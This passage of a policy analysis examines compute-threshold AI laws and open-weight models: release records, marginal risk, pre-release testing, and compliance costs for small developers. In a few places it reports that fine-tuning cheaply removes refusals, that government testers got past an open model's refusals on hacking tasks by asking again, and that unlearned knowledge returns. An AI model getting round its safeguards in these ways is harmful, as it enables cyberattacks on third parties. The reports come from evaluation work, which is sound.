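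These rules protect most people who adapt open models. The a16z letter warned that anyone who modified a covered model would be subject to SB 1047, but under the final text a startup spending $1 million on fine-tuning would not have become a developer. The Commission likewise says few modifications currently meet its criterion.

The rules are much less useful for finding dangerous modifications. The $42 run uses less than a millionth of the original compute but could still remove the model's refusals (renting machines large enough to hold the model would cost more than $42). Because the one-third test is only indicative, the Commission could argue that removing safeguards significantly changes the systemic risk, but it would still have to find the person who removed them.

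### The EU exemption and its limit

Under the EU AI Act, developers of some open models don't have to prepare technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model, and those outside the EU don't have to appoint a representative there. The Commission's reasons are that open models help research and innovation, and that publishing the weights, architecture and instructions for use already provides much of the transparency the documents are meant to ensure. Developers must still adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, since the weights show little about either.

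To qualify for the exemption, a developer must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model without payment. A licence does not qualify if it forbids commercial use or requires extra permission above a certain number of users, as Meta's Llama licence does for companies with more than 700 million monthly users. A developer may forbid specific dangerous uses if the restrictions are proportionate to the risk. It loses the exemption if it charges commercial users, or if it offers the model only on its own website and shows visitors advertisements.

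A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP loses the exemption, because the Act presumes that it has systemic risk. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that providers of such models must meet every obligation whether or not the model is open source. This limit fits the reasons for the exemption, since publishing weights can take the place of some documentation but doesn't show that the developer has tested the model for dangerous abilities or reduced the risks.

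But the exemption does little about the duties that open developers find hardest. It removes paperwork for models below the threshold, whereas continuing risk reduction and incident reporting apply only to models with systemic risk, which are not exempt. Developers that put such models on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, but they cannot change the copies people have already downloaded.

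### The case for openness

Advocates of open models object that laws built around control reflect the risks of openness but not its contribution to safety. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, published a joint statement making this argument in October 2023, just before the first international AI safety summit. The signatories, who included LeCun and Ng, accepted that people can misuse open models but pointed out that the same is true of closed ones. They argued that public access and scrutiny make technology safer, and warned that hasty regulation could concentrate power in a few companies.

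Earlier in 2023, Hugging Face and EleutherAI, a non-profit research group that trains fully open models, joined GitHub and others in asking EU lawmakers not to burden collaborative projects with rules designed for commercial products. When Meta released Llama 3.1 in 2024, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that wide access to AI models would let governments and large institutions, which have more computing power, keep smaller bad actors in check.

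Open weights have some well-established benefits. Researchers who study a model's internal workings often need its weights, and a hospital can run an open model without sending patient records to another company. Speakers of less common languages can adapt an open model whose developer didn't support their language. Users also don't depend on the developer's continued permission, as Anthropic's customers did when the company withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

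The claim that scrutiny makes models safer is harder to assess. Experts can't inspect weights for faults as they can source code, but outsiders can test an open model far more thoroughly than a closed one. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) concludes that this makes it more likely, though not certain, that someone will find harmful flaws.

Midha credits the whole current wave of AI to openness, because Google published the design of the transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, and OpenAI built on it. This is a good argument for publishing research, but Google shared a method, and none of the threshold laws restricts publishing methods.

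### The marginal-risk test

Advocates of openness also ask critics to compare a release with the world as it already is. The relevant quantity is the marginal risk:

marginal risk = risk if the developer releases the weights − risk if it does not

If a model provides only information that people could also get from a search engine or an older model, releasing it adds little risk, even if its answers look alarming. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, used this test in a July 2024 report that Biden's executive order had called for. The NTIA found too little evidence either to justify restrictions on open weights or to rule out future ones. It advised the government to monitor the risks and be ready to act.

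The test exposes a weakness in compute thresholds, which measure each model in isolation. The first open model trained with 3×10^26 FLOP might add a lot of risk and the fifth almost none, but a fixed threshold treats them alike. Tse and colleagues would instead set the level of scrutiny by comparing an open model with the best closed ones. A release that surpassed them would get the most intensive testing and an outside audit, and one well below them would get a light check.

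The result of the test depends on the baseline. A closed model with the same abilities is not a fair baseline for an open one if its developer monitors users and bans the dangerous ones. Small increases in risk can also add up, as Bengio and colleagues point out. Suppose each release raises the total risk by 2%, which regulators consider acceptable, and then becomes part of the baseline for the next. After 20 releases, the total risk is about 49% higher (1.02^20 ≈ 1.49).

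SB 1047 contained a partial version of the test that avoided this problem. It did not count harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get from sources other than covered models and their derivatives. A developer could have cited a textbook, but not a rival's covered model, to show that the information was already available.

### Stricter checks before release

Because released weights can't be recalled, an open developer should also need stronger evidence of safety before release than a closed developer, which can correct the mistake if it underestimates a danger. Advocates of openness tend to resist this conclusion. Tse and colleagues accept the reasoning, although one of the two organizations behind their framework publishes open models itself. They recommend treating an open model as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one, and judging it by the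 most dangerous version that a skilled attacker could produce.

A developer can estimate the risk from modified versions of its model by fine-tuning the model for misuse before release. OpenAI did this with its gpt-oss models and reported that the fine-tuned versions did not reach the capability level it classes as high.

Recent evidence makes these checks more important. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, compared open and closed models on hacking tasks in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The best open model, Z.AI's GLM-5.2, matched closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. Safeguards barely slowed the testers. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open model, occasionally refused a task, but the testers got past this by asking again.

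AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders, and the comparison does not show that open models will soon match the large jump that closed models made in April 2026. Kimi K3, another open model that AISI and its US counterpart tested later, was far behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. But it beat GLM-5.2, and its safeguards did not block offensive hacking tasks.

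Safeguards added after the main training run have a poor record. Tse and colleagues cite work in which models made to "unlearn" dangerous knowledge regained it after fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples. Removing dangerous material from the training data works better, because users can't restore knowledge the model never acquired. Bengio and colleagues report that such filtering can be ten times more effective against malicious fine-tuning than defences added after training. In one experiment described by Casper and colleagues, filtering took less than 1% of the compute used for training, though it also discarded many harmless documents.

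Filtering did not work when researchers tried a version of it on gpt-oss, and a user can still give a filtered model dangerous documents to read. It may be least useful against hacking, because attacking a computer system takes much the same knowledge as defending it.

Z.AI's next model, GLM-5.3, showed that stricter checks need not rule out open release. The company released it in stages in August 2026, citing the risk of misuse. Selected security partners tested the model first, then Z.AI offered broader access through its servers, and it published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Staged release gives the developer a chance to find problems while it can still fix them, and gives defenders time to prepare. It does not make the weights easier to recall, and a developer under no legal duty can skip the early stages when a competitor is about to release.

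Z.AI chose this procedure itself. A law could similarly require open developers to do more testing before release and exempt them from duties they can't perform afterwards, such as monitoring every user. That would answer the complaint that the duties are impossible, but it wouldn't satisfy advocates who think no developer should have to prove a model safe before sharing it. None of the threshold laws takes this approach, and none sets a lower compute threshold for open models.

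## Evidence on whether the rules reduced open-weight releases

Open-source advocates predicted that compute-triggered rules would lead developers to release fewer models with open weights. Lawyers call this a chilling effect, in which people give up something lawful because of a rule or the fear of one. There is little evidence of it so far. The rules have applied to very few open-weight models, and in the best-documented case of a company withholding its models from a region, the most likely reason is data protection law.

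### What a chilling effect would look like

A developer discouraged by a threshold law could respond in several ways, all of which have other possible causes:

- It cancels an open release, or sells access to the model instead. Companies also do this when a model disappoints or when they want revenue from it.
- It delays the release. Developers also delay to run safety tests or fix faults.
- It keeps the model out of one region. Privacy, copyright and competition law can have the same result.
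- It trains a smaller model to stay below the threshold. Small models are also cheaper to train and easier for users to run.

A threshold law imposes duties on developers of both open and closed models above the threshold, but some duties are easier to meet if the weights are private. Such a law should therefore reduce the proportion of models above the threshold that developers release openly, and have little effect on smaller models. A fall in open releases of models of all sizes would suggest another cause.

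Few cases are available to test whether the rules reduced open-weight releases. Only four of the 33 models that Epoch AI lists above 10^25 FLOP have public weights, so one company's change of plan can substantially change the results. Few rules have been in force, either. SB 1047 never took effect, and no compute-triggered duty applied to open-weight models in either the US or the EU between the end of Biden's order in January 2025 and the start of the EU's duties that August. California's duties followed in January 2026.

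### The release record

The table below follows the timeline in *Open Language Models*, a Harvard guest lecture (Lambert 2026), with some additions. Most of the compute figures come from Epoch AI. A tilde marks a figure calculated as six operations per active parameter per token. The token counts for those calculations come from the developers, except for DBRX's, which comes from Tramel (2026).

| Date | Open-weight release | Training compute (FLOP) | Rules at about that time |
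|---|---|---|---|
| Feb 2023 | LLaMA 65B (US) | ~5.5×10^23 | No compute threshold |
| Jul 2023 | Llama 2 70B (US) | ~8.4×10^23 | No compute threshold |
| Sep 2023 | Falcon 180B (UAE) | ~3.8×10^24 | Biden's order follows in October |
| Mar 2024 | DBRX (US) | ~2.6×10^24 | SB 1047 pending; European Parliament approves the AI Act |
| Apr 2024 | Llama 3 70B (US) | 6.3×10^24 | SB 1047 pending |
| Jun 2024 | Nemotron-4 340B (US) | 1.8×10^25 | SB 1047 pending |
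| Jul 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B (US) | 3.8×10^25 | EU publishes the AI Act |
| Jul 2024 | Mistral Large 2 (France) | 2.1×10^25 | EU publishes the AI Act |
| Sep 2024 | Qwen2.5 72B (China) | 7.9×10^24 | Newsom vetoes SB 1047 |
| Dec 2024 | DeepSeek V3 (China) | ~3.3×10^24 | Biden's order rescinded the next month |
| May 2025 | DeepSeek-R1, updated (China) | 4.0×10^24 | Repeal of the AI Diffusion Rule announced |
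| Aug 2025 | gpt-oss-120b (US) | 4.9×10^24 | EU duties begin |
| Aug 2025 | Grok-2 (US) | 3.0×10^25 | EU duties begin |
| Dec 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.2 (China) | 4.2×10^24 | SB 53 about to take effect |
| Dec 2025 | Mistral Large 3 (France) | Not established | SB 53 about to take effect |
| Jan 2026 | Kimi K2.5 (China) | 5.8×10^24 | SB 53 takes effect |
| Jul 2026 | Kimi K3 (China) | Not established | Illinois signs SB 315 |
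| Aug 2026 | GLM-5.3 (China) | Not established | EU can now impose fines |
| Oct 2026 | Muse Spark Open (US) | Not established | EU and California rules in force |
| Nov 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro (China) | Not established | EU and California rules in force |
| Dec 2026 | Ergo (US) | Not established | EU and California rules in force |

Nvidia, Meta and Mistral released three of the four open-weight models known to exceed 10^25 FLOP within about six weeks in the summer of 2024, even though the EU was about to publish the AI Act and California's legislature was debating SB 1047. The fourth model, Grok-2, was a year old when xAI published its weights in August 2025, the month the EU's duties began.

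The models that Epoch AI's estimates put above 10^26 (Grok-3, Grok 4 and, much less certainly, Claude Opus 4) were all released with closed weights. The usual American threshold has therefore not covered any open-weight release in the table whose compute is known. Supporters of the chilling hypothesis would expect this absence, but there would be few such releases even without a law, because training a model of that size costs a great deal and very few companies have done it.

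It is harder to tell whether the newest models exceed the compute thresholds. Meta's Muse Spark Open has 42 billion active parameters, so it would pass the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP after about 40 trillion training tokens and the American threshold of 10^26 after about 400 trillion. Amazon's Ergo has 55 billion, so it would pass them after about 30 trillion and 300 trillion tokens. Either model could plausibly exceed the European threshold, but neither is likely to have passed the American one in pretraining. Reinforcement learning would add to the total.

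Epoch AI estimates that eight leading open models released between May 2025 and January 2026 were trained with 4.0×10^24 to 5.8×10^24 FLOP, about half the EU's threshold of 10^25. If developers were shrinking their open models to avoid the EU's duties, one would expect the models to cluster just below the threshold. The estimates are rough, though, and a cautious developer might leave a wide margin.

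Alibaba's choices better fit the hypothesis that the rules reduced open-weight releases. It published the weights of Qwen3-235B, trained with 4.8×10^24 FLOP, but offered Qwen3-Max, which Epoch AI tentatively estimates at 1.5×10^25 FLOP, only through an online service. But a company that wants to charge for its best model would do the same without any law.

### Meta's European restrictions

The strongest apparent evidence is Meta's announcement in July 2024 that it would withhold multimodal models, which handle images or sound as well as text, from the EU. In a statement in Axios' *Scoop* (2024), the company blamed "the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". Meta carried out the plan through its licences. Its *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* grants no rights in multimodal models to people who live in the EU or companies based there. The policy exempts end users of products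 built on the models, and Meta explains elsewhere that companies based outside the EU may sell such products inside it. The restriction therefore mainly affects European developers, whom open weights are supposed to help.

Meta withheld its multimodal models from Europeans and attributed this to regulation, but the compute threshold can't be the main reason. Meta let Europeans use the text-only Llama 3.1 405B, whose training compute was nearly four times the EU threshold, while the multimodal models it withheld were smaller. The largest one in the Llama 3.2 family was built on a text model that took about 6.3×10^24 FLOP to train. The two Llama 4 models that Meta released in April 2025 took about 2×10^24 and 4×10^24 FLOP.

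Data protection is a better explanation. *Meta Withholds Models From Europe*, from Ng's company DeepLearning.AI, reports that EU regulators had told Meta it might be breaking privacy law by training on data from its social networks. But according to ITPro's *Meta won't release multimodal AI models in Europe*, Meta still planned to release the models in the United Kingdom, which has similar data protection law. British regulators may have been more accommodating. The article *Meta* from heise online also said it was unclear whether the company was worried about data protection, the EU's competition rules for large platforms or the AI Act. If the AI Act played a part, it was probably through duties that apply well below 10^25 FLOP, such as publishing a summary of the training data.

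Meta's later conduct also suggests that the threshold was not the cause. It put Muse Spark, a closed multimodal model, on the EU market on April 8, 2026, eight months after the Act's duties for new models began. Meta's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which the Act requires, lists information from Facebook and Instagram among the training data. Meta had not signed the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, but it was willing to offer a multimodal model under the Act.

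### Meta's turn to closed models and back

The second case is Meta's overall strategy. Until 2025, Meta was the most important American developer of open models. That July, Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source" (*Zuckerberg signals Meta won’t open source all of its ‘superintelligence’ AI models*). Engadget's *Is Mark Zuckerberg flip flopping on open source AI?* contrasts this with his earlier argument that open models would be safer than the alternatives. Meta then released no open model for more than a year.

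The best candidate for a cancelled release is Llama 4 Behemoth. Epoch AI estimated its training compute at 5.2×10^25 FLOP while it was still in training, which would have made it the largest open-weight model with a known compute figure. Meta announced it in April 2025 but did not release it with the rest of the Llama 4 family. The Wall Street Journal reported that May that Meta had delayed the model for a technical reason: its engineers were struggling to improve it enough. By then, Biden's order had been revoked and SB 1047 had been vetoed.

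Meta's motives for the wider change were at least partly commercial. According to The Nightly's *What you need to know from Mark Zuckerberg’s 6500-word vision*, the company had hired a new research team and wanted proprietary models it could charge for. Zuckerberg's stated worry about safety may also have been sincere, but it would be a reason to hold back weights whether or not the law set a threshold.

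In August 2026, Meta reversed course by releasing Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model that can run on a personal computer, and promising to open a version of its flagship. It announced that version, which has 816 billion parameters in total, on October 15 in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). Meta says it gave the model extra safety training because open weights carry risks of their own. The licence has "limited commercial terms", which allow many developers to use it for free. In *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions*, Chen (2026) treats the release as a qualified return to openness.

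The timing of Meta's decisions is the opposite of what we would expect if compute rules had driven them. Meta moved away from open weights when no compute-triggered duty applied to open models in the US or EU, and returned to them after California's law had taken effect, Illinois had passed its own, and the EU had gained the power to impose fines. One company's history can't establish how a law affected others, but Meta was the company that critics of the rules most often had in mind.

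When Zuckerberg announced the return, he complained about regulation in an essay that called for "removing the hurdles" that make it harder for American open models to compete. Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, reports that he mentioned Chinese rivals' advantage in training data. That advantage concerns what data American companies may train on, which a compute threshold does not affect. Nolan adds that Meta may also have wanted to regain momentum and reassure investors after its recent models fell short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's.

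### Testimony and surveys

The investors' evidence is mostly predictions. When a16z attacked SB 1047's shutdown duty in August 2024, it was predicting the effects of a bill that had not passed and never took effect, so it could not point to a release that the law had prevented. Such predictions deserve some weight because investors hear about plans that never become public, but a16z had a financial interest in the outcome. A prediction that companies will stop releasing models is also easy to check against what they did next.

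Microsoft's July 2026 letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, draws on the history of open-source software, which now supports most of the internet, to argue that openness created a shared foundation for American engineers. That is a good reason to value open models, but it is little evidence of whether compute thresholds have reduced the number of open-weight releases.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) surveyed developers who use AI models about what made open models difficult to use. Infrastructure or computing costs were named by 27%, and security, privacy or compliance by 26%. Security, privacy or compliance was named by 20% in Western Europe and Israel and 27% in North America, whereas one would expect a higher share in Europe if EU law were the main obstacle. The survey can't show whether the rules reduced releases, because its question combines legal compliance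 with security and most respondents use models rather than decide whether to release them.

In a smaller study of people closer to that decision, COMMUNIA (2026), a European association that campaigns for the public domain, reports on interviews with teams that build AI in the public interest. The teams described trouble with copyright. EU law lets rights holders opt out of having their work used for training, but there is no standard form for an opt-out, so developers must spend money and computing power interpreting notices in different formats. One scientific institution found that its status did not automatically qualify it for the more generous exception for research. These problems look like a real regulatory burden on open developers, and they apply to models of any size.

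### Releases that continued

OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b on August 5, 2025, three days after the EU's duties began. It was the company's first open-weight language model since GPT-2 in 2019. OpenAI had postponed the release twice, and Sam Altman said the second delay was to allow more time for safety tests. The model's training compute was about half the EU threshold. OpenAI designed the model to run on a single data-center chip, which is enough to explain its modest size.

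Other American companies also kept releasing open models during Meta's absence. In January 2026, the startup Arcee AI began publishing versions of Trinity Large, which has 400 billion parameters (Raschka, 2026, *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs*). Google released the much smaller Gemma 4 in April. In Europe, Mistral released Mistral Large 3 in December 2025. The model has 675 billion parameters, of which 41 billion are active, and would have crossed the EU threshold if trained on more than about 41 trillion tokens. Mozilla also points to a Swiss public consortium that released the weights, data and training code of a national model.

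Chinese companies have produced the largest releases. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, almost twice as many as DeepSeek-V4. Chinese companies are an imperfect comparison group because the EU's rules apply to any model offered in the EU, wherever it comes from. Their continued releases are therefore evidence against a strong chilling effect from the EU rules, but weaker evidence about American companies, which regulators can reach more easily.

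### How far open models trail closed ones

If the rules had discouraged the most capable open releases, open models should have fallen further behind closed ones. The size of the gap depends on the measure used.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses an index that puts models from different years on a common scale, and measures how much earlier a publicly available closed model first reached an open model's score. On December 3, 2026, the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Ergo, scored 323, which Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

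The lag is smallest on the day of a release and grows until the next one. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at release, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 and Kimi K3 was 95. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out in November. These figures show no steady widening as the rules took effect.

Epoch AI uses a different index and reports averages. Its estimate of the lag rose slightly, from three months in October 2025 to four months for the period since January 2026. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an October analysis by Barry for Epoch AI, found a wider gap in hacking ability. *How far behind are open models?*, a study of 17 tests, found that the lag was about twice as long on tests with private questions. One likely reason is that developers can prepare for public tests, deliberately or not.

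| Source | What it compares | Lag of the leading open models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, best public models | 93 days |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, average since January | 4 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of task a model can complete | 4.4 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Nine public tests | 4–6 months |
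| *How far behind are open models?* | Eight private tests | 8–10 months |

All of these measures leave out unreleased closed models, so the gap to the true frontier is probably larger. They also combine countries, and American open models have lost ground. The leading one was 71 days behind at release in July 2024 and 175 days behind in December 2026. That decline is the evidence that best supports the chilling hypothesis, but Meta's long absence accounts for much of it.

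### The use of Chinese open models

The most widely cited usage figures come from OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models. In December 2025, a16z and OpenRouter published *State of AI*, a study of about 100 trillion tokens of this traffic. They found that Chinese open models handled about 1% of weekly tokens in late 2024 and nearly 30% in some weeks of 2025, averaging about 13% over the year. Open models from all countries reached about a third of tokens.

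The Chinese share has probably grown since then. Mozilla reports that eight of the ten models that processed the most tokens on OpenRouter in August 2026 were open, and that Chinese companies built seven of those eight. That month DeepSeek overtook Google in weekly requests, after Google had led for 51 weeks.

These figures cover only OpenRouter. They leave out people who use ChatGPT or Claude directly, companies that buy directly from a developer, and anyone who runs a downloaded model on their own machines. OpenRouter's customers can switch models easily, so they are probably more sensitive to price than most users. Counting tokens also gives more weight to models that produce long answers. The figures show that many developers choose Chinese open models when switching is easy, but they don't show that Chinese models account for 30% of AI use worldwide.

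### Regulation, cost, competition and distillation

Commercial position explains most of the pattern. Mozilla estimates that open models account for roughly a third of AI use but only 4% of revenue. A company with a leading model can charge for access, so it gives up a lot by publishing the weights. A company that is behind has less to lose and can gain users, outside improvements and influence. This explanation fits the Chinese developers, and Meta when it was trying to catch up in 2023 and again in 2026. It fits Meta's closed period less well, because Meta was behind then too, although it had just spent heavily on a team that it hoped would take the lead. *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), from Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, also treats the future of open models as a question of economics more than ability.

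Distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one, lets a developer stay close to the frontier with less effort. That would help to explain why the gap is small. Meta used distillation to make Muse Glimmer from Muse Spark, and American companies accuse Chinese ones of distilling American models without permission. But distillation doesn't explain why a developer that has caught up then releases its model's weights.

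Some regulation has probably affected open-weight releases, but not the compute-triggered kind. European privacy law is the best explanation for the missing multimodal models. American export controls on advanced chips have made it harder for Chinese companies to train very large models, which probably explains better than the EU's threshold why their models stay below 10^25 FLOP. The US government also considered trade blocklists and executive orders aimed at open models in the summer of 2026, according to Open Source Initiative's *Why Openness Matters More Than Ever* (2026). Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban and decided against it. Such a threat could by itself discourage the open release of models of any size.

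### The strength of the evidence and how to improve it

| Claim | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| EU regulation kept some open models from European developers | Shown, by Meta's statement and licences; data protection is the likeliest reason |
| A compute threshold caused a developer to cancel or delay a particular open release | Asserted as a prediction; no documented case among those above |
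| Developers keep open models small to stay below 10^25 FLOP | Weak evidence against it; estimates sit well below the threshold |
| The rules caused a general fall in open releases | Strong evidence against it; large releases continued after the rules took effect |
| The rules discouraged projects that nobody announced | Possible, and public data can't test it |

A statistical study could not yet do much better, because there are too few models. Suppose that without a law developers would openly release a third of the models above a threshold (p₁), and that the law cuts this to a sixth (p₂). To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level of significance, a study would need this many models from before the law, and as many again from after it:

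n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)² ≈ 102

Epoch AI's list had 33 models in total. If Kumar and Manning's forecast is right, there may be enough models above 10^25 FLOP for such a comparison by about 2028, though few of them will date from before the EU's rules. Detecting a smaller effect would take even more models.

Confidential records could give an answer sooner. Developers must already notify the European Commission of any model that meets the threshold or that they know will meet it, so the Commission could ask each of them whether it had planned to publish the weights, when the plan changed and what reasons it recorded at the time. Researchers could then check whether plans for open release were dropped more often above the threshold than just below it. They could also compare developers with annual revenue slightly above and slightly below $500 million, because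 California's revenue test gives the two groups different duties for models of the same size. Records from the time of the decision would be much better evidence than later interviews, since a company that closed its models for commercial reasons may blame the law.

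## Costs to small developers and the charge of regulatory capture

California's $500 million revenue test addresses a complaint that startups and their investors had made since 2024, that safety rules cost small developers proportionally more than large ones. Many of them add that large AI companies support the rules for that reason. Either claim can be true without the other, since a well-intended law can still burden small developers, and a company can support a law in order to burden its rivals even if the law ends up costing them nothing.

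### How a fixed cost falls on different developers

Staff at every company covered by such a law have to read it, write the safety framework and set up a way to report incidents. Much of this work takes about as long at a small company as at a large one. Suppose the work costs $2 million, enough to pay five specialists $400,000 each for a year. That is 20% of the cost of a $10 million training run but 0.2% of a $1 billion run.

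A law's scope limits how bad this ratio can get, because developers outside the law pay nothing to comply. The table considers the smallest developer that each kind of rule could cover, using Heim and Koessler's 2024 computing prices.

| Who the rule covers | Smallest developer covered | $2 million as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone above 10^25 FLOP | $7 million training run | 29% |
| Anyone above 10^26 FLOP | $70 million training run | 2.9% |
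| Above 10^26 FLOP and $100 million in training cost (SB 1047) | $100 million training run | 2% |
| Only companies with over $500 million in revenue | $500 million in revenue | 0.4% |
| Only companies with over $1 billion in research spending | $1 billion in research spending | 0.2% |

Lowering a compute threshold with no revenue test from 10^26 to 10^25 operations makes the worst-case burden on developers ten times larger. Adding a revenue test of $500 million keeps the burden small at any compute threshold.

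The cost of the final training run understates what developers spend on a model, because they first spend a lot on experiments and failed attempts. Appenzeller and Perault (2025) estimate in an a16z article, *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds*, that as much as 90% of a model's cost comes before the final run. If so, the developer with a $10 million run has spent up to $100 million in total, and the $2 million could be as little as 2% of that.

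The financial cost also understates the burden on a small company, because the people building its model may have to do the compliance work themselves. In a16z's *What Counts as an AI Startup?*, a later conversation between the same two men, Appenzeller describes AI companies of seven people, most with doctorates in computer science and none with a legal background. He says writing a single impact report would slow such a company down substantially. A larger company can assign the report to other staff.

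Critics of the rules seldom put a figure on the cost. In its August 2024 letter to Senator Wiener, a16z called the burdens of SB 1047 "tremendous" but gave no estimate. The European Commission commissioned an estimate for a different part of the EU AI Act, whose rules for high-risk systems, such as hiring software, apply regardless of training compute. In that 2021 study, the think tank CEPS and two consultancies estimated that a company without a quality-management system would spend €193,000 to €330,000 setting one up and about €71,400 a year maintaining it. At the top of the range, the first year would cost about €400,000, or just under 5% of a $10 million training run. A frontier developer would probably pay more, since it also has to test for dangerous abilities and, under some laws, hire an outside auditor.

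The largest companies may pay very little extra. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in 2025, it said the law would formalize practices that it and many other frontier developers already followed. Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* takes OpenAI's and Anthropic's endorsements of the Illinois law as a sign that they don't expect compliance to be onerous. This suggests that the rules are affordable, but it also widens the cost gap between these companies and newcomers. A company that already has a safety team and a published framework pays only for the changes the law requires, while a new competitor has to pay for everything.

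### Andreessen Horowitz's objections to SB 1047

Wiener told a16z that SB 1047 spared startups because it covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. The firm replied that many startups, including several it had funded, had raised well over $100 million for training. But the bill covered a model only if its training used more than 10^26 FLOP and the computing for that one model cost more than $100 million. A company that raised $150 million and divided it among salaries, experiments and several models would not have met that test.

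In the letter, a16z also warned that the bill would soon cover many more models. It counted at least three above 3×10^25 FLOP, up from none 16 months earlier, and noted that training compute was growing about fourfold a year. This was the wrong threshold, because SB 1047 applied it to fine-tuning a model that the bill already covered. The three models were Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Llama 3.1 405B and probably GPT-4, which their developers had trained from scratch, so the relevant threshold was 10^26 FLOP.

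The firm had a better argument about who could change the thresholds. The draft allowed a new state agency to redefine the covered models from 2027, without limits. An investor who expects to wait years for a return can't put much trust in an exemption that an agency may withdraw.

a16z also objected to how developers would have to comply. Under the draft, a developer had to certify its model's risks under penalty of perjury and hire an outside auditor, although the industry had no standard tests of safety for the auditor to apply. Large software companies have "armies of lawyers" for such work, the firm wrote, while startups would have to pay outside counsel. It predicted that those lawyers would tell their clients to list every conceivable risk, which would make the certificates less informative. This seems plausible, and it would be a cost to the public as well as to the startups. Not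 every cost in the bill was fixed, though. Its fines, 10% of the cost of the computing for a first violation and 30% for later ones, rose with the size of the training run.

### Why a16z prefers a revenue test

By May 2025, a16z was recommending its own threshold for legislators who want to exempt startups. Appenzeller and Perault argued for using revenue, because a single company no longer bears the whole cost of training a model. One company may pretrain the model, another may fine-tune it, and a third may add reinforcement learning, which trains the model towards answers that score well. If one developer spends $40 million on pretraining and another spends $10 million fine-tuning the result, legislators have to decide whether the second developer's model cost $10 million or $50 million. The second developer may not know what the first one spent. Some developers also combine several models,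 or train a small model on a large one's output.

Appenzeller and Perault's most striking example is a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek made by fine-tuning Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama on about a million worked solutions from its own R1 model. They put the cost of the final training run at under $1,000. The formula for training compute supports this. If the solutions averaged 2,000 tokens, the run took about 8×10^20 FLOP, which would cost roughly $600 at Heim and Koessler's price. The model's cost is far higher if one includes the work that came before that run. Producing the solutions probably cost millions, and including all of Meta's and DeepSeek's related research brings the figure closer to $1 billion, about a million times the cost of the final run.

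This shows that a law needs a rule for dividing up costs, but it doesn't show that such a rule is impossible. The European Commission's guidelines count only the computation that the modifying company did itself. American legislators have been less clear. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan federal bill introduced in July 2026, would count "the original training run and any subsequent substantial modification". A startup that modifies another company's model could fairly ask whether the original run counts towards its own total.

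A revenue threshold avoids the problem, since a company knows its own revenue and one with plenty can pay for lawyers, but it is hard to decide where to set it. Appenzeller and Perault think the $5 million threshold in a Colorado proposal was far too low, and they mention a Texas proposal of $100 billion as one that would still separate startups from large companies. In 2025, a $100 billion threshold would have covered Google and Microsoft but not OpenAI or Anthropic, whose models legislators were most worried about. They have since pointed out that one company with few employees reached $500 million in annualized revenue in about 15 months. In California, such a company would be in the same legal category as Google if it also trained a model above 10^26 FLOP.

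A revenue test also does not cover a well-funded laboratory that has nothing to sell yet. That is acceptable if the aim is to protect startups, but the laboratory's model could be as dangerous as any other developer's.

### Whether a high threshold already exempts small developers

The main reply to the complaint about costs is Wiener's argument that a high compute threshold already exempts small developers. A company can't pass 10^26 FLOP by accident, and one that can spend $70 million on computing can usually afford a compliance officer.

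Appenzeller answers that any fixed number is "just a time bomb", because chips keep getting faster, and that a hobbyist will eventually be able to pass the threshold at home. By his figures, Nvidia's H100 performs about four quadrillion operations per second, a thousand times more than comparable chips ten years earlier. At that speed, a single H100 would need about 790 years for 10^26 operations. If chips improved by another factor of a thousand in the next decade, one chip would need about nine and a half months, or 29 days for 10^25. These times assume the chip always runs at full speed, which never happens in training. Much of the past improvement also came from using less precise numbers, which developers can't do indefinitely. Legislators therefore have years to act before hobbyists can reach the threshold.

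A threshold of 10^25 operations reaches startups much sooner than one of 10^26. A company with a thousand H100s can perform 10^25 operations within about a year today, even at realistic speeds, and many startups can afford to rent that many chips. The reply that compute thresholds exempt small developers is therefore convincing for 10^26, at least for now, but weak for 10^25. A law with the lower threshold needs a separate test of developer size to spare small developers.

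### Anthropic's framework and the leaked bill

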